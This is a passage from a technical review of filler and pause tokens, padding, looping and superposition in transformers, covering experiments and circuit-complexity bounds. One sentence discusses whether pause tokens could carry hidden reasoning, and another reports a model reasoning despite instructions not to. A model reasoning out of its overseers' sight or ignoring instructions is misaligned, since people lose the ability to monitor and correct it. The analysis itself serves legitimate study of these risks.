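| DeepSeek V3.2 | Multiplication | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Multiplication | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The benefit depends on the model and the task. DeepSeek V3.2 improved at multiplication but not at arithmetic. The largest gain that Baherwani and colleagues measured, 30 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. When given filler, this model reasoned in about 90% of its outputs despite being instructed not to. The researchers discarded those outputs, so the remaining problems may have been easier than average.

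An average can also hide large changes in both directions. DeepSeek V3 gained only 3 points on 2-fact addition, but in a test with counting tokens, filler turned 9% of the answers from wrong to right, so it must also have turned some right answers wrong.

### What the filler positions contain

Brauer and colleagues examined the filler positions with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer and scores every token as if the model had to answer at that point. For 2-fact addition in DeepSeek V3 with ten dots, the first number appeared mainly in the first few filler positions and the second in later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, it had usually recalled both facts but failed to combine them, since both numbers were still decodable but the sum was not.

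When the filler is already in the prompt, the model processes all the filler positions in parallel, layer by layer, so it can recall the two numbers at the same time. When the model generates the filler itself, each token requires a separate forward pass. Self-generated filler also helped Kimi K2.5, whose accuracy on the equation task rose from 28.7% to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

To test whether the model uses these numbers, Brauer and colleagues copied the attention keys and values at the filler positions of one question, the donor, into the model's run on another. If the model's answer depends on them, the donor's answer should become more likely.

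One experiment on 2-fact addition with 50 dots used pairs of questions that shared the second number but not the first. Transplanting all the filler positions raised the donor's answer 70 places, from rank 88 to rank 18 among the model's possible outputs. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was most often decodable raised it 65 places, while transplanting the other 41 raised it only 12 places. A test with the second number gave a similar result at a different set of positions.

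This is the clearest causal evidence that a large pretrained model produces intermediate results at different positions and later combines them. The traces are short, since each consists of recalling one number. Transplants also rarely changed the answer completely. In 1-fact addition with 100 dots, the model output the donor's answer in only 13% of cases. The model may still have received the original number by attending directly to the question, or the transplanted signal may have been too weak to determine the output.

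The experiment doesn't show whether one filler vector holds both numbers. A number appears on the position maps only if it has the highest score of all numeric tokens, so the maps can show at most one number per vector in each layer, even if a second number scores almost as high.

Brauer and colleagues also looked for the numbers without knowing them in advance. For each question, they added up the token scores over all filler positions and the second half of the layers, after subtracting the average over all questions. The two numbers were the top two numeric tokens for 35.2% of the questions DeepSeek V3 answered correctly and 74.1% of those Kimi K2 answered correctly. Because the totals combine all positions, they can't show that a single vector holds several values either.

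A second language model, used as a judge and given the 50 highest-scoring tokens, identified both numbers more often, in 82.3% and 90.0% of cases. It relied on related words in the list, such as fragments of element names. When the researchers removed those words, its accuracy fell to about the rate without a judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it fell to 39.2% and 28.2%. The judge was therefore partly using context to choose among the numbers in the list.

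The equation task is harder to explain as parallel work, because each value in the chain depends on the one before. Filler still nearly doubled accuracy. Without filler, the values appeared one after another through the layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but across many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. So filler does not seem to let the model run a longer chain. It may let several positions repeat the same chain, which would make the result more reliable, but the experiment doesn't test this.

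Transplants show that the model uses the filler on this task too. They raised the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15 and changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases, although the new answer matched the donor's in only 6.4%.

### More computation or different attention

Filler tokens also change the distance between the question and the answer and give the model new positions to attend to, so better accuracy alone doesn't prove that the model computes anything useful at those positions. Baherwani and colleagues raised this problem and found a case where it matters.

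Qwen3-235B solved 57.3% of multiplication problems when the prompt included no solved examples. Adding counting tokens as filler raised its accuracy to 60.9%. When the filler positions were blocked from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. These positions had no information about the problem, so they couldn't have computed any part of the answer. The filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the answer position distributes its attention.

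The kind of filler can also matter. With no solved examples, many kinds lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication, but with ten examples most kinds helped slightly. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy fell from 90.6% to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals. The model had started producing long texts instead of short answers. Filler can therefore change the kind of output a model produces as well as how much it computes.

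Other controls suggest that models use the filler to compute on the question. Brauer and colleagues found no benefit on their tasks when the filler came before the question, where it can't attend to the question. For Claude Opus 4.5, filler after a multiplication problem added 8.9 points, while the same filler before it added 1.6. But moving the filler also changes the distance between question and answer, so this control doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

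The transplants come closer to doing so. Donor and target had the same filler in the same positions and differed only in the stored contents, so a general effect of position or attention couldn't favour the donor's particular answer. In these tasks, the filler positions of DeepSeek V3 carry information about the specific question that affects the output. It is uncertain how much of the accuracy gain comes from that information, because the transplants measured changes in individual answers, not how much of the gain disappears without it. Blocking attention from the filler to the question in the same tasks would measure this more directly.

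Baherwani and colleagues also speculate that filler could give a model a workspace for considering several candidate answers at once. They trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct, but hardly raised the chance that a single attempt was. Greater variety between separate attempts would also explain this result, without any parallel search. They propose storing the filler's state once and drawing many answers from it. If the same few candidates kept appearing, the stored state would probably contain information about them, but researchers would still have to remove a single candidate to show that the model had worked on each of them.

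## What padding and looping add to a transformer's power

Filler tokens help some language models on some tasks, but experiments can't establish the most that extra positions could do. For idealised transformers, circuit complexity gives exact limits for both blank positions and repeated layers. These results start from an upper bound on what any transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute.

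### The TC0 ceiling

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if its numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens. That is enough precision to store a position, since 17 bits are enough to index 128,000 tokens, but too little to pack a long input into one vector, so the model has to spread its work over the positions.

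The proof replaces each operation with a small circuit. Attention is the hard part because it sums as many as n values and divides by a total. Majority gates can count the ones among n bits in constant depth, which AND, OR and NOT gates can't do. The upper bound can't be lowered to AC0, because a single attention head followed by an MLP can compute majority. If the head gives every position equal weight and each position's value is its bit, the output is the fraction of ones, which the MLP compares with 1/2.

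*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) divides the transformer into embedding, attention, MLP and output, and shows that each part has a TC0 circuit. The combined circuit also has constant depth because the number of layers is fixed.

Later proofs tightened the bound. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports that the first version for averaging attention allowed unrelated circuits for different input lengths, while later versions required L-uniform and then DLOGTIME-uniform circuits. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to softmax attention with polynomially many bits of precision, so increasing precision to that level doesn't let transformers exceed the bound.

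If TC0 differs from P, as conjectured, the ceiling means that no transformer of this kind can decide for every input length whether a set of rules such as "if a and b, then c" is consistent with given facts. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has a similar limit.

TC0 is only an upper bound on what a fixed-depth transformer can compute. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that an attention layer compares at most n² pairs of positions for an input of length n, whereas a TC0 circuit may have n³ gates, or n to any other fixed power. A transformer that works only at its n input positions may therefore do too few computations in parallel to solve some problems in TC0.

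### One padding token per assignment

Padding gives a transformer more space for computation. In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many padding tokens solve exactly the problems in FO-uniform TC0, answering a question Pfau, Merrill and Bowman had left open.

The proof uses a 1990 theorem that every problem in this class corresponds to a logical formula about positions in the input. The formula has variables such as i and j that range over positions, and tests such as "the token at i is 1" or "i comes before j". It combines these tests with AND, OR and NOT, and with the quantifiers "for some i", "for all i" and "for most pairs (i, j)". The number of variables, k, and the number of nested levels do not depend on the input's length.

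There are n^k ways to assign positions to k variables. The transformer gets one padding token per assignment, which stores whether each part of the formula is true under that assignment. The layers evaluate the formula from the inside out, one level at a time.

The formula "for most pairs (i, j), the bits at i and j are equal" has two variables, so for an input of length n = 8, such as 11010011, it needs 8² = 64 padding tokens. If a of the bits are 1, then a² + (8 − a)² of the 64 pairs match. That is more than half unless a = 4, so the formula is false exactly when half the bits are 1. No AC0 circuit family can perform this test for all lengths.

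Number the input positions from 0 to 7 and the padding tokens from 0 to 63. Dividing a token's number by 8 gives j as the quotient and i as the remainder. Four of the 64 tokens then look like this:

| Padding token | i | j | Bit at i | Bit at j | Bits equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 51 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 62 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

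The transformer evaluates the formula as follows:

1. Each padding token works out its pair (i, j) from its own number. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for division takes seven layers, whatever the input length.
2. Attention fetches the bits at positions i and j.
3. The MLP compares the two bits and stores the result at the token.
4. Each padding token attends equally to all 64 and reads the fraction that are true. Here it is 34/64, or 0.53, so the formula is true.

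If the last bit changes to 0, the fraction falls to exactly 1/2, and the formula becomes false.

A quantifier over one variable uses a smaller group of tokens. To check "for some j, the bits are equal", a token attends only to the eight tokens that share its value of i. When i = 3, five of the eight match, so the token gets 5/8. Any fraction above 1/16 means at least one matches. For "for all j", the threshold is 15/16, which 5/8 doesn't reach.

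Models with a left-to-right mask need more padding, because an early token can't attend to a later one. Appending a copy of the whole sequence for each layer solves this, because each copy can attend to the one before it. With ten layers, the example's 72 tokens would need another 720.

Conversely, padding does not take a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC0, because it only lengthens the input. The padded length is at most polynomial in n, so a circuit whose size is polynomial in that length also has size polynomial in n.

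A polynomial amount of padding can be enormous. In the proof, a formula with three variables needs a billion padding tokens for an input of length 1,000, whereas the filler experiments on language models used at most a few hundred. The proof doesn't show that every problem needs that many, and Svete and colleagues note that nobody has worked out the minimum for particular problems.

### Where padding provably helps

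An exact match with TC0 doesn't prove that padding is necessary, since transformers without it might already solve everything in the class. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that padding strictly increases what constant-depth transformers can compute, but only for constant precision, where the number of bits doesn't grow with n.

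One construction uses padding tokens, also called pause tokens, as the gates and wires of a Boolean circuit. The positional encodings specify which gates each wire connects. Two transformer layers evaluate each level of the circuit: the first copies values already computed onto the wire tokens, and the second adds up the values on the wires entering each gate. With width of order log n, where n is the input length, such transformers solve exactly the problems in AC0 if precision is constant, and exactly those in TC0 if precision grows as log n.

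London and Kanade prove the gain by comparing circuit sizes. For some fixed K, circuits with at most about n^K gates can simulate all of these constant-precision transformers that don't use pause tokens. But for every K, AC0 contains functions that need larger circuits, so the transformers cannot compute some AC0 functions without pause tokens.

This argument allows unrelated weights for each input length. For uniform families, London and Kanade proved a gain only for a fixed number of layers and a quasi-polynomial number of pause tokens, such as 2 to the power (log n)², which is about 10³⁰ for 1,000 input tokens.

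At logarithmic precision, nobody has proved a strict gain. A similar proof would need a function in TC0 that requires many wires, but the known lower bounds on the number of wires are only slightly above n. A circuit that simulates one attention layer already has on the order of n² wires, so those bounds can't separate the two kinds of transformer.

### Looping and complete problems

Looping, unlike padding, lets a model take more dependent steps, because the number of times it applies its block of layers can grow with the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that padded transformers that loop on the order of (log n)^d times solve exactly the problems in TC^d, for every d of at least 1.

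The proof uses complete problems to avoid building a separate transformer for each problem. If a class has a complete problem, a transformer can solve any other problem in the class by translating it into the complete one in its lower layers and solving that in its upper layers. The translation requires padding because each symbol of the translated input gets its own block of tokens, which lets the model compute all the symbols at once.

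The proof has three stages:

1. A padded transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute any translation expressible in first-order logic, because these translations lie within TC0.
2. Directed reachability is complete for NL under such translations, and a padded transformer solves it in about log n loops. It can therefore solve everything in NL, which includes any translation that needs only logarithmic memory.
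3. Evaluating a given circuit of depth (log n)^d is complete for TC^d under logarithmic-memory translations. A looped transformer evaluates such a circuit one level at a time, and so it can solve everything in TC^d.

Suppose the circuit in stage 3 takes the majority of x_1, "x_2 OR x_3" and "NOT x_3", and the input is 1, 0, 1. All gates start as undefined. In the first loop, the input gates receive their bits. In the second, the OR gate becomes 1 and the NOT gate becomes 0. In the third, the majority gate has inputs 1, 1 and 0, so it becomes 1. Each loop runs the same two layers and updates every gate whose inputs are ready, so the number of loops depends on the circuit's depth, not its number of gates.

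The reverse direction is simpler. A constant-depth circuit can simulate one pass through the block, so (log n)^d copies of that circuit in a row give a circuit of the required depth.

If the number of loops can be any fixed power of log n, the transformers solve exactly the problems in NC. Unless NC equals P, they still can't solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. The number of loops can also be large even for a small power. For 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, so (log n)³ is about 1,000, as many loops as tokens.

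### Two problems in logarithmic depth

For regular languages, looping is enough without padding. The construction treats each symbol as a function that maps the machine's current state to the next one. For example, a machine might have two states, on and off, where 1 switches the state and 0 leaves it unchanged. In the string 1101, the first two symbols together leave the state unchanged and the last two switch it, so the whole string switches it. The construction then combines pairs into groups of four, then eight, and so on.

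Merrill and Sabharwal give a model for this with eight repeated layers and nine final ones. For a string of 1,000 symbols, the eight layers run ten times, for a total of 89 layers. If the layers may have different weights, 45 are enough.

Graph reachability takes fewer layers but needs padding. The model uses the doubling over pairs of nodes described earlier, with one token for each pair (i, j). One padding token for each triple (i, k, j) stores whether short paths lead from i to k and from k to j. Each round updates the triple tokens from the pair tokens, then uses the results to update the pair tokens. The model has 17 initial layers, two that repeat and one final layer.

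This explains the earlier figure of 32 layers for graphs of up to 128 nodes. Both that depth and the 80 layers for graphs of 2.1 billion nodes are realistic, but the construction also needs an unrealistic number of padding tokens, about 2.1 million (128³) in the first case and about 10²⁸ in the second.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested the trade-off between depth and width on a hard regular language that requires the model to track the combined effect of a sequence of permutations of five objects. They trained ordinary transformers without loops and measured the longest prefix on which a model was at least 95% accurate, keeping the best run for each size.

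At a width of 512, doubling the number of symbols a model could handle took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four that the construction without weight sharing needs. According to the fitted line, 24 layers handle about 310 symbols. Widening the model had much less effect. With six layers, doubling the width added only about seven symbols, and a model with a width of 1,024 handles about 30. This result is based on only four widths, but it fits the theory, in which transformers with fixed depth and polynomial width stay within TC0.

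### Precision, width and volume

These theorems assume different kinds of transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal keep the width constant and let precision grow, while London and Kanade let the width grow. Svete and colleagues showed that most such choices don't matter once padding is available. They define a transformer's volume as its width times its bits of precision, which is the number of bits available at one position in one layer. Telling n positions apart takes log n bits, so they call a volume sufficient if it grows at least on the order of log n.

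With polynomial padding and sufficient volume, the problems a transformer can solve depend only on its depth and on whether its precision grows. AC^d has the same gates as AC0 but allows depth proportional to (log n)^d.

| Precision | Width | Fixed depth | Looped (log n)^d times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | From order log n to polynomial | AC0 | AC^d |
| From order log n to polynomial | From constant to polynomial | TC0 | TC^d |

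Two models with the same volume (width times precision) can differ in power. For 1,024 positions, one coordinate of ten bits and ten coordinates of one bit can each encode every position. But a head that attends equally to 1,024 positions gives each a weight of 1/1,024, which rounds to zero with only a few binary places. Adding coordinates doesn't help, because every coordinate has the same rounding problem. Constant-precision transformers therefore can't count without limit, even if their width grows polynomially with input length.

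Once a fixed-depth transformer has precision of order log n, more precision or width doesn't let it solve more problems. It still performs only a fixed number of attention operations, and constant-depth circuits can add vectors even when their width and the precision of their entries are polynomial in n. Extra width and precision give the model more space to store intermediate values, but don't increase the number of steps that can build on earlier results.

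The growing precision applies to activations, not to all the weights. London and Kanade found that transformers with constant-precision weights can still compute all of TC0, provided that the MLPs can compare a number exactly with a threshold. This is relevant to quantised models, which store weights in few bits to save memory.

Svete and colleagues also showed that FO-uniform circuits solve the same problems as the L-uniform circuits in the 2025 looping theorem when d is at least 1. At that depth, FO-uniform circuits can themselves carry out the logarithmic-memory construction that L-uniformity allows. Fixed-depth circuits are too shallow to do this, so the two classes may differ at fixed depth.

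Much less is known about transformers without padding. Svete and colleagues conjecture that if the volume is only of order log n, unpadded transformers cannot solve some problems in AC0 or TC0, depending on precision. The conjecture assumes that larger polynomial-size circuits of the relevant type can solve more problems, which nobody has proved for uniform AC0 or TC0.

Very wide vectors might replace padding. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2024 result by Zhiyuan Li and others that transformers of polynomial width capture all of AC0 at constant precision and all of TC0 at logarithmic precision. That result allows any choice of weights for each input length. Svete and colleagues still consider it an open question how far width can replace padding.

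Little is known about volumes that grow more slowly than log n, which are too small to give every position a distinct name. One kind of unpadded transformer with constant width and precision can solve exactly the problems expressible in first-order logic with only two variables and the order of positions. These problems are a small part of AC0. Whether padding would let such transformers solve more problems is an open question.

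### Compared with chain of thought

Chain of thought also adds dependent steps, but each step has to wait for the previous token. The table compares the three methods for models with on the order of log n bits of precision. Its chain-of-thought results come from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

| Addition | Dependent steps | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | Within TC0 |
| Polynomial padding | Fixed | Exactly TC0 |
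| Polynomial padding and looping | Order (log n)^d | Exactly TC^d |
| Chain of thought, order log n tokens | Order log n | Within TC0 |
| Chain of thought, order n tokens | Order n | Within quadratic time |
| Chain of thought, polynomially many tokens | Polynomial | Exactly P |

Padding is the most parallel option because it needs only one pass. Looping runs the block more times, but each pass still updates all positions at once.

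Log n loops reach TC^1 while log n written tokens stay within TC^0 (see the fourth row) because a loop can pass more information from one step to the next. With a two-token vocabulary and 1,000 input tokens, a chain of ten written tokens has only 1,024 possible forms. A constant-depth circuit can examine them all in parallel, check whether every token in each chain is the one the model would have written, and use the single chain that passes. A loop passes on the vectors at every position, so there are far too many possible intermediate states for a polynomial-size circuit to list.

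Longer chains of thought can solve problems that padding and polylogarithmic looping cannot, unless NC equals P. London and Kanade argue that this limits the risk of hidden reasoning in pause tokens, because these tokens only help with work that the model can do in parallel. They add that written training examples mostly show sequential reasoning, so they do little to teach a model to reason in parallel.

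### From suitable weights to trained models

All these theorems describe how a transformer's power scales as input length grows without limit, but real models have a maximum input length and a fixed number of bits. A width of 4,096 with 16 bits per coordinate gives a volume of 65,536 bits, far more than the 17 needed to identify one position among 128,000. A failure that the theory predicts for long inputs may therefore never appear at the lengths people use.

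Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use averaging hard attention, which attends only to the positions with the highest score and weights them equally. Softmax can approximate this if the scores are far enough apart, but in these constructions they are very close together. Each position z is represented by the direction of the vector (z, 1), so neighbouring directions get closer as z grows. For a query at position 100, the normalised dot products with positions 100 and 101 differ by about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1.

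Svete and colleagues prove that softmax can reproduce hard attention exactly at logarithmic precision, but they adjust its sharpness to the input length and don't know whether a single setting could work for every length. Their proofs use fixed-point arithmetic and rely on rounding after each operation to turn small differences into clear decisions. The results, especially the upper bounds, may not carry over to the floating-point numbers that most models use.

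The largest gap is that training may not find weights that solve a task, even when such weights exist. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories, including AC0 and TC0, with the performance of small trained transformers and large language models. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. Majority is outside AC0, but transformers learned it and applied it to longer inputs than they had seen in training. Parity, which is true when the number of ones in the input is odd, is in TC0, but the small transformers couldn't fit even their training data. Altabaa and colleagues therefore attribute that failure to optimisation, not to a limit on what transformers can express.

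London and Kanade had the same difficulty when they trained two-layer transformers on the parity of 20 to 300 bits. When the only target was the final answer, no version did better than chance at any length, with or without pause tokens. They then added hints, which required the model with pause tokens and the model without a left-to-right mask to predict whether the input contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on. The masked model without pause tokens had to predict the parity up to each position, because only its last position can see the whole input. Its accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. The model without a mask stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and the model with pause tokens did better still, even with the mask.

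## Whether superposition accounts connect to the circuit-complexity results

Padding gives a transformer more positions to compute at, while superposition, a separate resource, lets it fit more into each vector. Existing theorems partly settle whether a model with enough parallel traces in its vectors could get past the limits from circuit complexity. The rest of the answer depends on inferences that nobody has proved as separate theorems.

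### Packing stays within TC0

The TC0 upper bound holds for every choice of weights, whatever the directions in a vector represent, so it covers a network that packs 4,000 small computations into overlapping directions. Svete and colleagues proved the bound for any polynomial width and precision, so it also holds for much larger vectors.

Packing could still affect which TC0 problems a model of a given size can solve, but the class is too coarse to show this. Reducing a circuit from n³ gates to n², for example, doesn't move a problem into or out of TC0.

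The proved savings are polynomial. Hänni and colleagues show that a network of width d can emulate about d^1.5 gates per level, and Adler and Shavit show that n neurons can compute at most about n² freely chosen outputs. By these results, packing lets a network of width w match an ordinary network of width at most w². Merrill and Sabharwal prove, under standard conjectures, that a fixed-depth transformer can decide graph connectivity only if its width grows faster than any polynomial. The square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so packing can't make a transformer of polynomial width wide enough. This last step is an inference, but it agrees with the ceiling.

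When each input has its own coordinate, a network can compute the ANDs of all pairs of m features with a number of neurons that grows as a power of log m, instead of about m²/2. This count excludes the m inputs and the m²/2 readouts, which a Boolean circuit would also need, so the total circuit size is still polynomial in m.

### Room in vectors and room at positions

Svete and colleagues proved that once a transformer has polynomial padding, volume beyond order log n adds no power. Packing traces into one vector therefore doesn't make a padded model more powerful, because the model can give each trace its own position. Space in a vector and extra positions are then interchangeable, up to polynomial factors.

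Without padding, a transformer may have to store many truth values at each position. For a logical formula with three variables over an input of 1,000 tokens, the padded construction uses a billion tokens, each with one truth value. An unpadded model would have to fit a million truth values into each of its 1,000 positions. If every combination can occur, that takes a million bits per position, or 62,500 coordinates of 16 bits. If exactly five of the million are true at any time, 93 bits are enough to record which ones. Packing could therefore matter greatly in unpadded models, provided that the values are sparse and the layers can compute with the compressed code. The padding theorem doesn't establish whether either condition holds.

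Equal numbers of bits don't guarantee equal power in other architectures either. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) studies state-space models, which read tokens one at a time and keep a state of fixed size. In general, neither a state of w numbers with p bits each nor a state of one number with wp bits can simulate the other. They are interchangeable only when the model can generate intermediate reasoning steps while it reads.

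### More traces and longer traces

Running four traces in parallel through 32 layers gives four results, each at most 32 layers deep, rather than one result 128 layers deep. Only more layers, more loops or thoughts fed back as input add dependent steps.

Extra traces can shorten a chain, though, if parts of it can run at the same time. Suppose a machine with S possible states has to take 1,000 steps. One trace can run the first 500 steps from the known start, while S more traces run the last 500, one from each possible middle state. The final state of the first trace then determines which of the others to use. A machine with two states needs three traces for this. A machine with 20 bits of memory has about a million states, so halving the chain takes about a million traces.

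Feature superposition is poorly suited to this method because all the traces run at once. In the earlier embedding of small networks of width 16 into layers of 4,096 neurons, superposition lost its advantage over separate neurons when 16 networks were active. Superposition therefore seems to help least where parallel traces would shorten a computation most. This is an inference from one construction, but a count of the bits required also supports it. A table of the final state for each of S starting states can take S log₂ S bits, or 21 million for the machine with 20 bits of memory, and no encoding can shorten it if every table is possible.

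### Counting the bits in a search state

The same kind of count shows when a compressed vector can hold a summed search state. If the vector alone has to identify the set of reached nodes, different sets must give different vectors. A graph of 1,000 nodes has 2^1,000 possible sets of reached nodes, so identifying an arbitrary set takes 1,000 bits. Only about 8.3 × 10¹² of these sets have exactly five nodes, so 43 bits are enough to identify one of them.

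| Nodes reached out of 1,000 | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 43 |
| Exactly 50 | 282 |
| Exactly 100 | 464 |
| Exactly 500 | 995 |
| Any number | 1,000 |

A volume of order log n can therefore hold only a fixed number of nodes, however large the graph is. If the search may reach half of all nodes, the model needs about n bits, which requires either a wider vector or more positions, such as n positions that each store whether one node was reached.

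At ordinary sizes, a vector runs out of readable directions before it runs out of bits. A vector with 768 coordinates of 16 bits has 12,288 bits, far more than the 1,000 needed to record any subset of 1,000 nodes. But the next layer has to read the set with fixed weights, and interference limits how many nodes it can tell apart. For reliable ANDs on random sparse inputs, Li and colleagues derive a width of about 2k ln m when k of m features are active and k is far smaller than m. By this formula, five active nodes among 1,000 need about 70 coordinates, and 72 need about 1,000, the same as one coordinate per node. The formula is a limit for very large sizes and is too optimistic here, so compression stops saving coordinates at fewer than 72 active nodes. A compressed vector is therefore enough while the search has reached at most a few dozen nodes.

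The count covers only what the vector has to carry by itself. Later layers can also attend to the prompt and recompute part of the set, but in a breadth-first search they would have to repeat the earlier steps, which takes more layers.

### Reachability by repeated squaring

A theorem about looped models comes closest to linking summed states with circuit depth. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that one looped layer can answer every reachability question on a directed graph in 1 + ⌈log₂ D⌉ loops, if the shortest path between any two connected nodes has at most D edges.

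Every node has its own position with 2n coordinates. Half of them identify the node, and the other half contain a 1 for each node that it is known to reach and a 0 for the rest. This second half is a summed search state, and each loop updates it as follows:

1. The position attends almost equally to all nodes in its own set.
2. Attention averages the sets stored at those nodes and adds the result to the position's own set.
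3. A threshold at 1/(2n) sets every entry above it to 1 and the others to 0.
4. The MLP adds edges from a second graph, which is stored in the weights as memorised facts.

The threshold removes attention to nodes outside the set. These nodes receive at most 1/(4n) of the attention in total, while each node in the set receives at least 1/n.

Suppose the prompt contains the chain 0→1→2→…→8. The table compares the set at node 0 with the set in the two-layer continuous-thought construction, which follows one more edge with each thought.

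| Loops or thoughts | Looped model, position of node 0 | Continuous thought from node 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| 3 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 3 |
| 8 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 |

In the third loop, node 0 copies the set at node 4, which by then contains every node up to node 8. The method is called repeated squaring because each loop multiplies the table of known connections by itself. For a chain of 1,000 edges, the theorem gives 11 loops, compared with 1,000 thoughts.

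The looped model does much more work in each step because it finds the nodes reachable from every starting point, although the question concerns only one. With about 1,000 nodes, its table has about a million entries, and each loop takes on the order of a billion operations. Zhu, Wang and colleagues caution that their theorem bounds the number of loops, not the total work. The theorem also assumes unmasked attention, a Boolean threshold in place of normalisation, and an input that already gives each node a vector listing its edges.

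This is still not feature superposition, because each node has a separate coordinate. The table also doesn't require wide vectors. Merrill and Sabharwal's padded construction stores it at constant width, with one token per pair of nodes, and also needs on the order of log n loops. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, likewise keeps a state for every pair, so L loops can cover routes of 2^L edges. The speed seems to come from looping and squaring, while the choice between wide vectors and extra tokens only determines where the model stores the table.

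Overlapping directions could make the vectors narrower only while the sets stay small. On the 1,000-edge chain, node 0's set contains 65 nodes after six loops and 129 after seven, which is beyond the break-even point estimated above. A graph of many small, separate groups would be more favourable, since no set could outgrow its group.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues also trained looped models. On a synthetic arithmetic task with up to 24 operations, a three-layer model that ran its layers four times got 92.2% of the longest problems right. An ordinary 12-layer model, which used the same amount of computation, got 34.8%, and a three-layer model that ran its layers once got 11.0%. In a separate test, looping didn't increase how much factual knowledge a model could store, which stayed at about two bits per parameter. These results fit the view that loops add computation steps but not storage capacity,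 but they don't show that the models learned repeated squaring.

### Latent thought as circuit depth

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) connects continuous thought directly to circuits. It uses "latent thought" for both continuous thought and looping. Its basic result is that written reasoning can carry out a computation in a number of steps proportional to the computation's size, while latent thought needs a number proportional to the computation's depth. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions arranged in ten levels. A model can write out the additions one at a time or do a whole level in each latent step.

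With polynomial width and on the order of log n bits of precision, (log n)^k latent steps solve exactly the problems in TC^k, while the same number of written tokens can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). Xu and Sato prove the limit on written tokens by dividing the chain into blocks of log n tokens. A constant-depth circuit can simulate each block, so the total depth grows only with the number of blocks. Latent thought is therefore strictly more powerful in this setting if TC^(k−1) and TC^k differ, which nobody has proved.

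Reachability is in NL and therefore in TC^1, so the theorem implies that some continuous-thought model can solve it in on the order of log n thoughts. Xu and Sato don't draw this conclusion, but it means the rate of one edge per thought is specific to the two-layer construction. A faster model could store the entire table of connections in a single thought, which takes a million entries for 1,000 nodes, and square the table at each step. So a wider vector can reduce the number of dependent steps, but only for problems that circuits can also solve in parallel.

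This proof links circuits to vectors that hold many results at once, but not to feature superposition, because the vector it uses has about as many dimensions as the circuit has gates. The proof also allows a different model for each input length.

Written reasoning has its own advantage, because the model samples its tokens at random and can therefore estimate how many solutions a problem has by testing random candidates. Xu and Sato prove that latent thought with deterministic hidden steps can't match this in general, assuming that some counting problems have efficient randomised approximations but no efficient deterministic ones.

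The researchers tested the predictions on looped models, which they found easier to train than continuous thought. On graphs with 32 nodes, looped models decided connectivity with 95.8% accuracy using four loops, while written reasoning reached 81.4% with 16 steps and 100% with 64. For the edit distance between two strings, looped models reached 90.7% with eight loops, and written reasoning reached 94.8% with 64 steps. The results support the comparison between depth and size, but the experiments did not test continuous thought itself.

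### Different assumptions

Superposition results assume that few features are active, but a circuit family must give the correct output on every input. A circuit for majority, for example, must handle inputs in which half the bits are 1. If each level has m = 1,000 gates and at most s = 500 of them output 1, the emulation by Hänni and colleagues needs a width of about 25 million, compared with 1,000 if each gate has its own neuron.

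The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, mentioned earlier as a reason to think sparsity is necessary, is one example of complexity theory directly limiting superposition, but the limit applies only to a single layer without sparsity.

Superposition results also tolerate some errors. The emulating network may fail on a fraction of sparse inputs that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/m. If s is fixed, there are only about m^s sparse inputs, so for large enough m the permitted number of failures is less than one, and the emulation is exact on all of them. This argument doesn't work if s grows with m.

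The number of features a network can handle also depends on how success is defined. For ANDs of r features, Li and colleagues compare requiring reliable answers with the stricter requirement that the expected number of errors approach zero. At the same width, the stricter requirement reduces the maximum number of features to roughly its r-th root. For ANDs of two features, a maximum of a million would fall to about a thousand.

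Small errors can also become large as inputs grow. Mohsenvand trained a network to find the highest-priority item in sets of up to 16. When the network used its usual soft counting, its accuracy fell to 42% on sets of 4,096. When it used exact comparisons with the same weights, its accuracy was at least 99.96% at every size tested. The looped reachability theorem and the constructions by Hänni and colleagues also depend on rounding between steps.

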